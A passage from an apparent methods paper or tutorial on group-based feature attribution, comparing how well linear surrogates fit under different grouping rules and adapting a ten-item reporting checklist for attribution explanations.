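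In the four-unit example, one can fit a linear surrogate to two groups and use it to predict the outputs for all 16 combinations of single units. The table compares the correct grouping with one that puts a and d together. A negative R squared means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average output.

| Groups | R squared on whole groups | R squared on single units, group counts only when complete | R squared on single units, equal shares |
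|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and d separately from them | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.36 |
| a and d; b and c | 0.81 | −0.07 | 0.41 |

Both groupings look good when tested on whole groups. With the first rule, the correct grouping predicts every output exactly and the wrong one fails, a difference that didn't show up in the usual test. With equal shares, the correct grouping does worse because a, b and c don't contribute separately.

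The rule that works best suggests how the network uses a group. If predictions are accurate only when a group counts as complete, the network probably needs its parts together, which Zheng and colleagues' $Q$ is also meant to measure. If equal shares work well, the parts contribute separately and a finer partition would lose little. A third possible rule, that any visible part is enough, would fit a network that can recognize a dog from either its head or its legs. If no rule works, the scores may still predict what happens when whole groups are hidden, but they don't support conclusions about anything smaller.

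### What to report

Readers cannot repeat many of these checks if the explanation is given only as a picture. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions, but they stress that it is not an agreed standard. The right-hand column applies each item to explanations based on groups.

| Checklist item | Details for a group-based explanation |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Network, training data, and whether the scores explain a probability, a raw class score or something else |
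| Features and display | How the groups were made, and any smoothing, thresholds or removal of negative scores |
| Reference | The colour, image or text that fills the gaps |
| Meaning of absence | Whether the filling depends on the visible part, and how likely each mask is |
| Sampling design | How the masks are drawn and how many there are |
| Mathematical properties | For example, whether the scores add up to the change in output |
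| Approximation and randomness | Number of runs, random seeds and the uncertainty of each score |
| Sanity check | Result of randomizing the weights or the training labels |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each, with its settings |
| Known failures | Problems likely in this case, such as groups that are larger than the cue |

The checklist makes an explanation easier to reproduce and criticize, but it only requires describing the groups, not comparing them with other groups. A faithfulness score could also come from a test that reused the explanation's masks, so the report should indicate whether the test masks were new.

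The checklist also has no item for how many settings the researchers tried. In the chest X-ray experiment, researchers could have published any one of the four columns on its own and disclosed all its settings. If they also reported all their results, including unfavourable ones, for every partition, filling and mask distribution they tried, readers could see whether the published explanation was typical.
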